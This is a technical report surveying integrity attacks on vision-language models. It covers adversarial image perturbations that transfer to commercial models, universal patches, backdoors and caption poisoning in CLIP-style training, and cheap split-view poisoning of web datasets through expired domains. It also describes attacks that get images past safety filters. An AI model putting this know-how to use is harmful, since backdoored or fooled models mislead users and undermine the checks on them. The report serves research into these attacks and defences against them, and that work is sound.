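# Integrity attacks on multimodal models that leave normal behaviour intact

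## What an attack on integrity is

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs and answer questions about charts or medical scans, and engineers have adapted them to steer robots. An integrity attack is deliberate interference that makes a model produce wrong outputs that serve the attacker's aim. This report covers integrity attacks that leave the model handling ordinary inputs about as well as before.

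Suppose a captioning model describes ten thousand holiday photographs correctly. The next photograph has a small sticker in the corner, and the model produces a sentence that an attacker wrote months earlier. Nothing in the earlier captions revealed the attack. Attacks like this belong to adversarial machine learning, the field that studies deliberate attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Much of the field's vocabulary dates from work on spam filters and intrusion detectors, and some of it is an awkward fit for a model that writes sentences.

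### How a vision-language model works

Most vision-language models have three main parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, long lists of numbers that record what is in it. An adapter, small compared with the other two parts, converts those vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted vectors together with the user's question and writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. With E for the encoder, A for the adapter and L for the language model:

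answer = L( A( E(image) ), question )

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives a more general version. Each kind of input (image, text, audio, video) has its own encoder, a fusion step combines the encoders' output vectors, and a decoder generates the output. Fusion can simply put the vectors side by side, or it can use cross-attention, in which one kind of input guides the processing of another.

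Developers often start from an encoder that someone else has trained on a large collection of images. Jain and colleagues point out that a model built this way inherits the encoder's weaknesses, so a picture crafted to fool an ordinary image classifier may also fool a vision-language model. The language model receives the picture only as the encoder's vectors. If the encoder turns a photograph of a cat into vectors typical of a dog, the rest of the system can work as designed and still write a fluent paragraph about a dog. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, describe this as the usual course of an attack on the image side, with the error starting in the encoder and spreading through the later stages.

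*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March of that year, reports that overlapping information across inputs does not necessarily make a model more robust. The text of a question often contains hints about the picture, yet altering the image alone can be enough to mislead the model. Researchers have also built attacks that alter the image and the text together.

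### Where an attacker can reach it

An attacker can manipulate a vision-language model through its training data, its weights, or the inputs it receives once it is in use.

Training data is the most exposed of these because it is large and comes from many sources. Developers commonly scrape it from the web, and Vassilev and colleagues note that a large dataset is often a list of labels and links to other people's servers. Anyone who controls one of those servers can change the training examples it hosts. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. The poisoning rate is the share of examples that the attacker supplied or altered. In clean-label poisoning, each poisoned example still appears to have a correct label or caption, so a person reviewing the data would find little wrong with it.

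A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they determine how it responds to an input. An attacker can tamper with them directly and offer the altered model, or a component such as an encoder, for download. NIST calls this model poisoning. Further training on clean data, the obvious remedy for someone who downloads the model, may not remove the planted behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which it survived such fine-tuning, and other work in which it survived additional safety training.

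Attacks through inputs at the time of use require the least access. The attacker alters an image before the model receives it, or leaves an altered image on a web page where the model will come across it. Neither method changes the model itself.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the answers. Gray-box attackers know part of the system, such as the model's design but not its weights. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box attackers, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, and 9 mix these assumptions. Black-box attackers can often work around their limited access by crafting an image against a public model and then using it against a closed one.

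Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The incidents they list involve Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept updating on new material from outside, and none was a vision-language model. The case for concern about multimodal poisoning therefore rests largely on demonstrations by researchers.

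### Integrity, availability and privacy

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker tries to violate. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes a system perform badly at its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker's objectives. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. In a privacy compromise, the attacker gets restricted information about the training data, the model's weights and design, or the private material that a deployed system can access.

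A wrong caption is the standard multimodal example of an integrity violation. The attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the model describes something that is not there. Jain and colleagues describe images of this sort that led Google's Bard chatbot to give incorrect descriptions, although the images had been optimised on other encoders.

*Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises an attack on availability called Verbose Images. A language model stops writing when it produces a special token that marks the end of its answer. The attacker adds an imperceptible pattern to an image to delay that token, so the model keeps writing and uses more time and electricity. The attacker may not care what the long answer contains. Enough such images would tie up the computers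 that serve everyone else.

The privacy example is membership inference, where the attacker wants to know whether a particular photograph was in the training set. A model's loss, a measure of its error, tends to be lower on examples it was trained on than on comparable new ones, because training reduces it. In the simplest version, the attacker measures the loss on an example and concludes that it was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. With a vision-language model, the attacker could measure how well the model predicts the photograph's original caption. Membership can itself be sensitive information. For example, if the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership reveals a diagnosis. Most of the membership attacks that Vassilev and colleagues review target classifiers, so their success rates do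 not carry over directly to models that write text.

The division predates these models. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used an intrusion detector, which labels network activity as normal or as an intrusion, as their running example. An integrity attack got intrusions labelled as normal. An availability attack caused so many errors of both kinds that the detector became useless and its administrators might switch it off. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added a privacy category in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, remarking that the earlier scheme had not captured privacy violations.

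For an intrusion detector, an integrity violation is a false negative. A captioning model has no false negatives in this sense, because it has no class of "intrusions" to miss and there are endless possible wrong captions. NIST instead defines an integrity violation by the attacker's objective, which makes the category usable for models that generate text. This makes intent part of the definition, so the same wrong caption can be an ordinary mistake or an integrity violation, depending on whether someone deliberately caused it.

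The 2025 edition is still the latest finished one. NIST released a draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), on 9 November 2026. The draft again arranges attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST's announcement (2026), it concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and is open for comment until 18 December.

### Evasion, targeted poisoning and backdoors

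Attackers have three main ways to violate integrity.

An evasion attack alters an input at the time of use and leaves the model unchanged. Given a model F, an input x and a desired output a, the attacker looks for an alteration δ that makes F(x + δ) as close to a as possible, subject to a limit on the size of δ. In an image, limiting the change to each pixel produces a faint pattern over the whole image, while limiting the number of changed pixels produces a few conspicuous spots.

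In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses certain inputs in advance and poisons the training data so that the trained model gets those inputs wrong, with little effect elsewhere. Nobody has to alter the inputs at the time of use. The original form of the attack targets a handful of specific images, but Vassilev and colleagues also describe versions that affect a subpopulation, meaning every input that shares some feature. A model poisoned this way might, for example, misidentify one politician in any photograph. "Targeted" here means that the attacker has picked the inputs, whereas for evasion attacks it usually means that the attacker has picked the output.

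A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern, an object, a phrase or some other condition. The first published example, BadNets (2017), put a small patch on some of a classifier's training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The classifier then learned to assign that class to any image with the patch. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and the input, to trigger it. This is slightly too strict for some recent designs. Jain and colleagues describe a backdoor that activates whenever the conversation turns to a particular object or concept, so the user supplies the trigger without knowing it. Such a backdoor differs little from targeted poisoning.

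Stated formally, a backdoored model F has to meet two conditions. Let x be an input (an image together with its text), let y(x) be a correct answer to it, let T(x) be the same input with the trigger inserted, and let a(x) be the answer that the attacker wants. Then

F(x) ≈ y(x) for clean inputs x, and

F(T(x)) ≈ a(x) for triggered inputs.

A clean input is one that the attacker has not altered and that carries no trigger. The definition includes "approximately" for two reasons. No model is right every time, so the attacker only has to match the performance of an unattacked model. A question about an image also usually has many acceptable answers, so "correct" means close enough in meaning. The attacker's answer a(x) can be one fixed sentence for every input or depend on x, as when the attacker wants an accurate caption with a single false detail.

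The two conditions conflict to some extent, since the same weights have to produce both behaviours, but large models seem to have ample capacity for both. The model learns the trigger as one more feature of the data, like fur or wheels. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features without further assumptions about the attack.

### Clean performance and attack success rate

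Each condition has its own measure. Clean performance is the model's score on clean inputs, using whatever metric suits the task. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

In an invented example, a model answers the question "What animal is this?" for each of 1,000 test photographs, 100 of which show dogs. An attacker wants the model to answer "dog" whenever a small yellow square appears in the image.

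| | Honest model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 1,000 clean photographs | 820 (82.0%) | 814 (81.4%) |
| Answers "dog" on the 900 other animals, with the square added | 18 (2%) | 855 (95%) |

Clean performance has fallen by 0.6 percentage points, a difference that two training runs without an attack can produce by chance. The attack success rate is 95%. This calculation excludes the 100 photographs of dogs, because "dog" is the right answer for them and counting them would inflate the rate. The clean model's 2% is also worth reporting because it shows how often the attacker's answer appears without a backdoor.

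Neither figure means much alone. A model that answers "dog" to everything has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean performance would be 10%, and its owner would quickly discard it. Other measures add detail about stealth. For example, the false activation rate is the share of clean inputs on which the attacker's behaviour appears.

When a model writes whole sentences, both measures require a decision about what counts as a match. Researchers typically score clean captions by their similarity to captions that people wrote. For the attack, they may check whether the output contains a certain phrase, or have a person or another model judge whether it conveys what the attacker intended. Strict and lenient tests can give quite different success rates for the same attack, so comparisons across papers need some care.

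An evasion attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its performance on clean inputs doesn't change either. A poisoning attack alters the weights, so the attacker has to work to preserve clean performance. Researchers who propose a backdoor therefore report both clean performance and the attack's success rate.

The same two numbers show why integrity attacks are harder to notice than attempts to ruin a model outright. Vassilev and colleagues observe that availability poisoning is usually detectable because it causes a large drop in standard performance metrics. A backdoor barely lowers them. If one input in 10,000 carried the yellow square once the model was in use, and the model got every one of those inputs wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The attacker therefore has good reason to keep the trigger rare, and NIST's glossary lists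 rarity in the normal operating environment as a requirement for an effective attack. A backdoor is designed to preserve performance on clean inputs, so a good score on them doesn't rule one out.

### Where the categories overlap

NIST sorts attacks by goal, and one technique can serve several goals. Poisoning is the clearest example. For predictive models, which classify inputs or estimate quantities, Vassilev and colleagues list clean-label poisoning and model poisoning under both availability and integrity. For generative models, they list data poisoning under both.

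Huang and colleagues had already shown both uses of poisoned training data. In one study, the attacker tried to make a spam filter unusable by sending it messages full of ordinary words. Once the filter had trained on these messages as spam, it began to block legitimate mail, and the user would be tempted to switch it off. In the other study, the attacker injected extra traffic into a network while a detector was training on it, so that the detector would later miss a real attack while its owners continued to trust it.

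For generative models, NIST's index also places backdoors under privacy. This makes sense when a model has access to information worth stealing. For example, a trigger could make an assistant repeat a confidential document that its operator had given it, while on every other input the assistant would not reveal it. The attacker makes the assistant give a wrong answer in order to leak the document.

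A triggered refusal is harder to classify. For example, a backdoor might make a model reply "I cannot help with this image" whenever a certain company's logo appears. The attacker chose this wrong output, so the attack fits the definition of an integrity violation. But it also prevents people with pictures of that company's products from using the service, which is an availability breakdown only for them. NIST's account of availability covers this kind of partial denial, since it includes attacks that block specific capabilities and leave the rest of a system running.

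A jailbreak gets a model to produce material that its developer has trained it to refuse. For generative models, NIST places this under a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, which covers attempts to get around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. Vassilev and colleagues describe a triggered version, in which poisoning plants a word or phrase that works as a universal jailbreak. This is a backdoor, but its output may be accurate, because incorrect instructions for something dangerous would not help the attacker.

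These cases do little to undermine the division, which describes attackers' aims. The formal condition for a backdoor is the same for all of them, since the attacker's answer a(x) can be a false caption, a refusal, a leaked document or a forbidden recipe, and the two measures apply to each in the same way. A defender looking for hidden triggers can also hardly know in advance which of these a trigger will produce. The difference matters more for judging harm, because a false caption and a leaked medical record hurt different people and call for different remedies.

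### A narrower use of the word

Jain and colleagues use "integrity attack" more narrowly. Their survey divides attacks on multimodal models into four families: integrity attacks; safety and jailbreak attacks; control and injection attacks, which make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's; and poisoning and backdoor attacks. The techniques they place in the integrity family all act when the model is in use. Some make small changes to an image or a sound, some use reusable artefacts such as printed patches, and some target the stage where the model combines image and text. The survey puts backdoors in the last family, with other attacks on training, even when they cause the model to produce a false caption.

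The survey discusses 88 works and gives full details for 65. Of these 65, 20 fall under integrity, 21 under safety, 14 under control and 11 under training-time attacks. These add up to 66 because one work, which plants a jailbreak by poisoning, belongs to two families. Images or video feature in 58 of the 65. The counts reflect where researchers have put their effort, but they are weak evidence of how common each attack is in practice. They also leave out preprints that had not passed peer review, which make up much of the literature in such a fast-moving field.

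The scheme has no family for availability or privacy, so it is not a finer version of NIST's. It sorts attacks both by what the attacker wants and by when the attacker acts, and the authors acknowledge that many attacks span more than one family. This is useful to someone protecting a training pipeline, who will want all the training-time attacks in one place. But it puts a false caption from an altered image and one from a poisoned dataset under different headings, although both deceive the reader in the same way.

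In their survey, Jiang and colleagues use "data integrity attack" for poisoning and backdoors and "adversarial attack" for altered images, which is nearly the reverse of the usage in Jain's survey.

From here on, this report uses "integrity attack" in NIST's wider sense, which covers altered inputs, poisoned data and tampered weights, provided that the result is a wrong output that serves the attacker. "Trigger" refers only to what activates a backdoor. Jain and colleagues also use the word for patches that mislead a model nobody has tampered with, but those are evasion attacks by the definitions above.

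## Altered images that mislead an unmodified model

Evasion is the simplest integrity attack that leaves normal behaviour intact. The attacker alters the image but not the model's weights, so the only evidence is in the image, and an audit of the model would find none. The attack stays hidden as long as neither the people who see the image nor the filters that screen it detect the alteration.

### The search for a small alteration

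For a model F, an image x and a wrong answer a, the attacker looks for the alteration δ that solves

minimise L( F(x + δ), a ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

L is a loss, a number that shrinks as the model's output gets closer to a. This is the targeted form of the problem. In the untargeted form, which Jain and colleagues also set out, the attacker only wants the answer to be wrong and so maximises the loss against the correct answer. For a model that writes text, a natural loss is the negative log-probability of the attacker's sentence, summed over its tokens:

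L = − Σ log p( aₜ | x + δ, question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁ ).

An attacker who has the weights can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect L. The attacker then nudges each pixel in the direction that helps the attack, trims any change that exceeds the bound, and repeats the process.

The bound ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no single value in the image changes by more than ε. A digital image usually stores each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Setting ε to 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A pixel with the values (120, 64, 200) could become (128, 56, 203), and hardly anyone would see the difference.

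Even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. With 17 options for each, the attacker still has roughly 10^185,000 images to choose from. Moving every value slightly in the direction that favours the attacker can also have a large combined effect on the encoder.

The bound only approximates what people notice. Eight levels of noise might be invisible in a picture of foliage but visible against a clear sky. Most of the results on commercial models described below use a bound of 16 levels, which is easier to see.

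### Transfer to closed models

Companies do not publish the weights of the leading commercial models, so attackers run this calculation on open models, called surrogates, and send the resulting image to the commercial model. This can work because encoders trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar features.

Attackers mostly aim at the encoder. They pick a target image, say a photograph of a dog, and alter the source image until open encoders E₁, E₂ and so on give both pictures similar vectors:

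minimise Σₘ [ 1 − cos( Eₘ(x + δ), Eₘ(x_target) ) ], subject to the same bound.

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Using several encoders makes the search less likely to rely on a quirk that only one of them has.

The target can also be text. Developers train image encoders such as CLIP's together with a text encoder, so that a photograph and its caption have nearby vectors in a shared space. An attacker can therefore alter a picture of a car so that its vector moves towards the one for "a bowl of soup". Jain and colleagues call such inputs adversarial illusions. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes versions that start from images or sounds and lead to wrong text, images or audio. The attacker does not need to know how the vectors will be used. A captioning tool and an image search engine built on the same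 encoder could both misidentify the car as soup.

Getting a closed model to make a chosen mistake used to be much harder than getting it to make any mistake. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest held at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. One team reported that its untargeted attack fooled many undefended classifiers that had not been used to build it, at rates near or above 90%, but that its targeted attack did not transfer well. Later researchers have kept using the competition's images as source pictures, including in the studies of Bard and its successors below.

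### Google Bard in 2023

In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether images altered to mislead other models would also mislead Bard, a commercial chatbot that had recently begun to accept images. They changed the pixel values of 100 photographs by up to 16 levels and asked Bard to describe them.

The researchers compared two attacks on Bard. The first used three open encoders to alter an image so that its vectors were as far as possible from those of the original. The second used three open vision-language models to alter the image so that a chosen wrong sentence became more probable. Any wrong description would have sufficed, but the second attack targeted a specific one because, if it had only made one correct description less likely, Bard could still have given another.

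Dong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when Bard got the main object wrong, not when it mistook the colour, number or background. The attack on the encoders succeeded 22% of the time and the attack on whole models 10%, compared with 0% for unaltered photographs. In one case Bard described a panda's face as a woman's. The researchers suggest that the encoder attack did better because vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do.

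Using more surrogates also seemed to help. In a trial on 20 images, attacks using a single encoder succeeded on at most one image (5%), while attacks using all three succeeded on four (20%). With so few images, this is weak evidence by itself, though later attacks also rely on several encoders.

The same 100 altered images misled GPT-4V 45% of the time, Bing Chat 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86%. Bing Chat also refused 30% of the images because it detected noise in them, so the attack was no longer stealthy in those cases, even if the images looked normal to a person.

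Bard had filters that rejected pictures of faces and violent or pornographic images. These filters were also models, so they were open to the same kind of attack. With changes of up to 16 levels, Dong and colleagues got 4% of the faces in one collection and 8% in another past the face filter. With changes of up to 32 levels, the figures rose to 7% and 38%.

### Commercial models in 2025 and 2026

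*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which sharply improved targeted attacks on commercial models. The paper reports success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. M-Attack compares random crops of the altered image with the target, whereas many earlier attacks compared whole images. Cropping forces recognisable detail into local regions. The study judged success both by looking for keywords in the model's description and by having a language model rate how closely that description matched the target.

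*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found that M-Attack was inefficient because its crops changed at every step, so successive steps pushed the image in almost unrelated directions. The paper's revised attack, M-Attack-V2, made the steps somewhat more consistent and transferred better in later comparisons.

The broadest recent test is by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack matches the altered image to the target both as a whole and region by region, giving less weight to regions that have no good counterpart. It also optimises over brighter, darker and tinted copies of the image, so the result depends less on how a particular company's system processes pictures. Removing these copies lowered the success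 rate by 18 percentage points, more than removing any other part of the attack.

In August 2026 they tried 1,000 pairs of source and target images on five commercial models, with changes of up to 16 levels:

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
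| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

Jia and colleagues had the attacked model describe both the altered image and the target image. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and they counted a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 as a success.

To decide where to alter an image, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, covered parts of it, asked a model about what remained, and noted which parts changed the answers most. They then concentrated the attack on those parts. When they used an open model for this step, with no advance queries to the commercial model, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 121 advance queries per image to the commercial model itself, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%.

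Extended reasoning gave little protection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking was still misled by 60% of the images made using the open model. Pixel values again changed by up to 16 levels, typically by about 8. The authors acknowledge that results were weaker under tighter limits.

These results are much stronger than those on Bard, especially as the attacker now chooses what the model will recognise in the image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested the Bard study's optimisation method as a targeted attack on the same three models, and it succeeded only 4% to 7% of the time.

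### How far to trust the success rates

The rates depend a good deal on what counts as success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used the same kind of similarity rating as Jia and colleagues but set the threshold at 0.3. They also gave each target image three keywords and had GPT-4o check the descriptions for them. On GPT-5, where their stronger attack had a 97% success rate, 91% of descriptions matched at least one keyword and only 22% matched all three. The attacker can usually convey the general subject but often not the details. The headline rate may therefore greatly overstate how useful these attacks are for producing a particular false statement, such as a wrong name or number.

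A language model acting as judge may also make mistakes. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 300 samples and found 93.7% agreement. This suggests that their judge was fairly reliable, but it does not show where the threshold should be.

Both teams ran M-Attack and FOA-Attack, the 2025 forerunner of Jia and colleagues' method, on two of the same commercial models. Both allowed changes of up to 16 levels. Their results are hard to reconcile:

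| Attack and model | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 30.9% |
| M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 42.5% |
| FOA-Attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 34.0% |
| FOA-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 47.4% |

The lower threshold might explain some of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's higher figures for Gemini, but not their lower figures for Claude, which a more lenient test should also have raised. The teams also used different surrogates, slightly different prompts and different numbers of images (100 pairs against 1,000). Any of these differences might matter, but the published figures do not show which did. It seems unwise to call one company's model more robust than another's based on a single study.

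Sampling alone can shift the results noticeably. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on one success rate is around 8 to 10 percentage points. Jia and colleagues' attack averaged 75.0% across six commercial models on their full set of 1,000 pairs, but 85.5% on an apparently easier set of 100 pairs used for additional experiments.

They used those 100 pairs to test defences that process the image before the model receives it. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each value with the middle one among its neighbours, lowered it to 60.5%. The most effective of the six defences, a learned method called DISCO, lowered it to 58.7%. Most of the attacks still succeeded, even though Jia and colleagues had not tailored their attack to these defences. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the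 attack against it, could include the filter in the optimisation and would probably do better. Heavier filtering would also remove detail that the model needs on clean inputs.

Attack success also varies between versions of a model, and newer versions are not always safer. In Jia and colleagues' tests, attack success fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used a different task, in which models judged whether an image and a text matched after an attacker had altered both. It found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models. A company can also change its image processing or filters without announcing it, so each rate describes a service as it was when tested.

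In the tests on Bard and its successors, the models mostly had to describe the whole picture. Jiang and colleagues summarise work on open models in which altered images made captions much worse but answers to specific questions only slightly worse. An attack's success rate on captioning may therefore overstate the danger to someone who asks a medical model about one feature of a scan, though it could understate the danger if the attacker optimises for that question.

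### One patch for many images

The attacks so far need a fresh optimisation for every picture. An attacker can instead look for one alteration that works on many. Let x ⊕ p be the image x with a patch p pasted onto it. The attacker collects a varied set of images x₁ to xₙ and solves

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ L( F(xᵢ ⊕ p), a ).

If the set is varied enough, the patch may also work on pictures outside it. The attacker usually limits the patch's area but lets the pixels inside it take any value, so the patch is conspicuous but easy to reuse. Someone could print it and put it in front of a camera. The same averaging can also produce a universal perturbation, a faint pattern that covers the whole image.

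A successful patch closely resembles a backdoor trigger. An unmodified model attacked with such a patch meets both conditions that define a backdoored model, and could have the same clean performance and attack success rate. But the patch exploits a weakness that the model acquired in ordinary training. The attacker found it by searching and did not plant it.

An attacker who searches for a patch has to accept whatever pattern the optimisation produces, which is often a garish texture. Planting a backdoor gives the attacker more choice, because almost anything can serve as the trigger, including an ordinary object that would look natural in a photograph.

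If a defender finds a pattern that reliably changes a model's answers, the pattern alone does not prove tampering, since unmodified models can have such patterns too. One possible check is to try the pattern on a separately trained model. A planted trigger should have little effect there, whereas a patch that exploits features common to both models may still work. The check is not conclusive, because many patches fail to transfer to a second model and would be mistaken for planted triggers.

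The AnyDoor attack resembles a backdoor even more closely. It adds one universal perturbation to many images, and the model gives the attacker's answer only when the user's question also contains a chosen phrase. Jiang and colleagues classify it as a "test-time" backdoor. Under the definitions used here, it is an evasion attack because the model's weights never change.

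## Poisoned captions in web-scraped training data

An attacker who adds a few false captions to a training set may not have to alter any images afterwards. Carlini and Terzis (2021) were the first to study this attack on models like CLIP, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. These models learn from images and captions scraped from the web, and nobody reviews the pairs by hand. Developers reuse the image encoders from CLIP-style models in many vision-language models.

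### How captions train an image encoder

CLIP's image and text encoders learn their shared space in small steps. Each step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes s(i, j), the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, for every combination. The loss is

L = − (1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ) + log( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(j,i)/τ) ) ].

The fraction in the first logarithm is close to 1 when image i is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The other fraction is close to 1 when caption i is much more similar to its own image than to the other images. The learned parameter τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect both fractions. Contrastive training reduces L, which draws each image and its caption together and pushes the image away from the other captions.

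The trained model can classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. Unless stated otherwise, clean accuracy below means zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

An attacker might add a photograph of a deer with a caption about a truck. Whenever that pair comes up in training, moving the photograph's vector towards the truck captions lowers the loss. Correctly captioned pairs counteract this by training the encoder to put deer near captions about deer, but none of them includes this photograph, and a network with tens of millions of weights can learn an exception for one image. Carlini and Terzis attribute the attack's success to such overfitting, which is worse in contrastive models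 than in ordinary classifiers.

A single false caption might still fail, because the text encoder can also reduce the loss by moving the caption towards the deer photograph and leaving the photograph where it was. This doesn't help the attacker, because a classifier will later compare the photograph with other truck captions, which have not moved. The attacker therefore pairs the same photograph with many different truck captions. Training then tends to move the photograph, because that is easier than moving all the captions. The captions can be rough. Carlini and Terzis reused captions from the dataset that contained the target word, and for "basketball" these included a description of a hoop on a rural house.

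### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch on two web-scraped collections of 3 million and 15 million image-caption pairs. For targeted poisoning, they chose a photograph and an ImageNet class at random and added between 1 and 512 false pairs. They trained 32 models and counted how many assigned the photograph to the chosen class.

Attacks using three false image-caption pairs among 3 million succeeded about 40% of the time, while a random guess would land on the chosen class 0.1% of the time. In the larger collection, attacks using 15 false pairs, the same poisoning rate, succeeded about 20% of the time. The 40% figure has a margin of error of around 17 percentage points because it comes from only 32 models, but the attack still works far more often than chance.

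The backdoor attack added a small checkerboard patch to many different photographs and gave them captions about the target class. The patch was the only thing the photographs had in common, so the encoder learned to associate it with the class. Each model could hold only one backdoor, so every poisoning rate needed 32 new models, and testing three rates took about 10,000 GPU-hours. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or 300 image-caption pairs, the backdoor worked about 50% of the time.

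None of the attacked models had significantly lower clean accuracy. It would be odd if three pairs in 3 million had lowered it.

Later researchers got higher success rates from similar attacks. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) poisoned only 75 of 3 million pairs, and their backdoor worked 95% of the time. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) reached 100% with a poisoning rate of 0.01%. The captions may explain part of the gap. Carlini and Terzis used only captions already in the dataset for their backdoor, while the later teams used stock phrases like "a photo of a banana", which closely resemble the captions in the zero-shot test.

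All these models are small by commercial standards. Their clean accuracy is 17% to 19%, compared with 59.6% for OpenAI's public CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs. Some evidence suggests that size does not protect a model. When Carlini and Terzis held the number of poisoned pairs at 300, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened once the dataset passed a million. Larger encoders were also easier to attack. One with a million weights never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did.

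### What the embeddings reveal

Measuring success rates took so much compute that Carlini and Terzis introduced another measure. They put the trigger on two unrelated photographs and calculated the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors. Pairs without the trigger had a similarity of about 0.1. In a model whose training data was 0.01% poisoned, pairs with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78, about five standard deviations higher. They call this standardised gap the backdoor z-score. It is a good proxy for the success rate because the chance that two images get the same label rises steeply with their similarity. It also varies less from model to model, so eight models per setting were enough.

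In a related comparison, Bansal and colleagues measured the similarity between the encoder's representations of each photograph and of a copy with the trigger added. The average similarity, converted from the distances they report, was 0.80 in a clean model and 0.19 in a backdoored one. In the backdoored model, the trigger had replaced most of the information the encoder would normally record about the picture.

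The embeddings reveal attacks that clean accuracy misses, but both measures require knowing what the trigger looks like, which a defender usually doesn't. However, the poisoned photographs in the training set contain the trigger, so a defender who has that set can look for images with unusual embeddings.

### Getting poison into a web-scale dataset

Carlini and Terzis assumed that an attacker could insert image-caption pairs into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption.

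Many large datasets are lists of links and captions, and some of the domains they point to have expired since the dataset's publisher visited them. Whoever buys such a domain decides what later users download from it. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calls this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user get different images from the same link.

Buying enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, would have cost $60 in 2023. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was already this vulnerable on the day it was released, because some domains had expired while its makers spent nearly a year collecting it. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought expired domains from ten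 of them and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images.

Someone who buys a domain controls the images on it but not their captions, which is less control than Carlini and Terzis assumed an attacker would have. Carlini and colleagues got around this by choosing links whose captions already suited the attack. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the data, and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen image the chosen label 60% of the time, though this figure is rough because it comes from one trained model and ten target classes. A variant meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the time.

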